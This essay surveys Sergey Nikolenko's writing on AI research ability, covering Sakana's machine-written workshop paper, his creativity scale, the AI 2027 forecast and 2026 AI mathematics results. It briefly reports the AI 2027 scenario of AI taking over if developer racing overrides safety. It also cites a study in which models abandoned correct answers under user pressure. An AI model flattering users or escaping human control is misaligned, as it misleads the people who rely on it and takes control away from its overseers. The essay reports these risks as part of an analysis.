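Nikolenko assessed AI's abilities in most detail in March 2025, in Synthesis AI's *The Creativity Scale*. He began with two new systems built around existing language models. Google's AI Co-Scientist used six kinds of agent to propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in simulated debates and refine the best. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how some bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. In two days it produced the hypothesis that his team had taken years to reach and had not yet published. Nikolenko was impressed, but warned that early hype often proves exaggerated and that a collection of language models can't do laboratory work.

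The Japanese company Sakana AI went further with its AI Scientist-v2, which came up with a machine learning idea, wrote and ran the experiments, and wrote the paper. Sakana's staff gave it the topic of a workshop at a leading conference and chose three of its papers to submit. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones. They gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, apparently out of ten and high enough for acceptance. They would probably have rejected the other two. Sakana then withdrew the successful paper, as planned.

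Nikolenko had predicted on his Telegram channel that sceptics wouldn't change their minds. He accepted most of the objections he expected from them: the paper reported a small negative result, a workshop has a lower bar than the main conference, and peer review is erratic. He still called it a very significant milestone, because AI was starting to create scientific knowledge and not just help people create it. The improvement since August 2024 was considerable. He had found the papers from Sakana's first version competent but uninspired, about good enough for a master's thesis.

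He then ranked ways of finding new knowledge on a scale of creativity, from random search at the bottom to Einstein's discovery of general relativity at 10. He gave language models on their own a 6. He wrote that they lacked deep causal understanding and mostly completed patterns, but wondered whether people do anything different. He also knew of no case in which a single prompt had led a language model to produce a new research result from start to finish.

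He gave no number for language models inside systems like Google's and Sakana's, because he thought nobody knew what the models could do. He borrowed the idea of "unhobbling" from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. A model may have abilities that stay hidden until someone gives it room to reason, tools to use or other agents to work with. He therefore expected "years upon years of very impressive progress" from existing models even if GPT-5 never came. The AgentCoder result is a good example of such a gain, but a few gains like it don't show how many years of progress remain.

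The post is also where he comes closest to measuring the speed of progress. In February 2024, he recalled, language models were advancing through school mathematics to mid-level olympiad problems. That October, the mathematician Terence Tao compared working with o1 to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". By March 2025, a machine-written paper had passed peer review. These examples span 13 months, but they involve different systems and tasks, and each is a highlight, so they show more about what AI could do at its best than about how reliably it could do it.

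Nikolenko answered "No, far from it" when he considered whether the singularity had arrived. He still thought research was probably the most important ability, since better research can lead to better AI. This is Good's argument, but Nikolenko could now name specific systems. He also noted that AI had passed human level in games such as chess, and asked his readers what an 11 or a 25 on his scale would look like.

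### What he took from *AI 2027*

A few weeks later, in Synthesis AI's *AI Safety I* (2025), Nikolenko looked back at his October 2023 essay and wrote that a year and a half was "an eternity in current AI timelines". He was describing how quickly the field changes, not estimating when AGI will come.

The dates in the post are other people's predictions. When Nikolenko was halfway through writing it, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the coming years. He reported their view that AGI by 2027–2028 was plausible, and that AI would take over between 2030 and 2035 if competition between developers then overrode safety. In the scenario's good ending, people stay in charge of an equally transformed world.

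Nikolenko interrupted his summary to ask whether readers found it plausible that racing would override safety concerns, and answered "I do!" He didn't say the same of the dates. He probably took them seriously, since he clearly respected the forecasters and wrote that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about language models had been mostly right. But elsewhere in the post he reported other people's dates without adopting them, including Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction of superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that had already passed. He himself still wrote of AGI "if and when it arrives".

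Kokotajlo and his coauthors soon moved their dates later. In November 2025 he said that events were going somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*, and that he now expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Forecasts generally shifted back towards earlier dates in early 2026.

In his post, Nikolenko described "emergent" abilities, which are almost absent in smaller models and then appear in larger ones without special training. Some of these jumps may come from how researchers score models. If a task requires ten correct steps, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes about 3% of tasks, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 60%. The underlying skill could improve smoothly while the useful ability appears suddenly, so even gradual progress may give people less warning than slow takeoff suggests.

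Nikolenko did see some reasons for optimism. Early writers on AI risk had feared machines that could act in the world before they understood what people meant. Instead, developers first built language models with a good deal of common sense, and in spring 2025 these models still struggled to operate a web browser. He called recent work on understanding how neural networks work internally a genuine advance.

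He was more pessimistic than optimistic because progress in capabilities "far, far outstrips progress in AI safety". He gave the example of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers had several promising remedies, but in a February 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues, leading models still abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one under pressure in 14.5% of cases. Sycophancy was only one of an unknown number of faults, and it had already become its own research field.

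### Mathematics in 2026

Nikolenko's remark that no language model had produced a research result from a single prompt was out of date 19 months later. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published more than 700 preprints on some 400 open problems in mathematics. In an interview about this, reported by the Russian news service Vesti on 4 December, he called the change a revolution and an unprecedented flowering of mathematics, and said that 6 October was probably the most important day in the subject's history.

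Some of those results may have taken more than one prompt, so they may not meet his exact condition. But the condition mattered in 2025 because it separated doing research from helping with it, and AI was now doing a large amount of mathematical research. His broader expectation, that AI would soon contribute much more to science, held up very well.

It is harder to say where this puts AI on his creativity scale. He had put general relativity at the top because Einstein rethought what gravity is, which is different from answering a question others have already asked. On 28 November, RBC, another Russian news outlet, cited a *Financial Times* report that AI was solving problems mathematicians had worked on for decades, but that researchers couldn't always understand the proofs. A proof can be correct and important without offering a new way to think about its subject.

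Vesti reported no estimate from Nikolenko of when AGI would arrive. He was talking about mathematics, where a computer can check many of the answers, as it can in programming. His remarks don't indicate how soon he expects AI to match people at work that a computer can't check.
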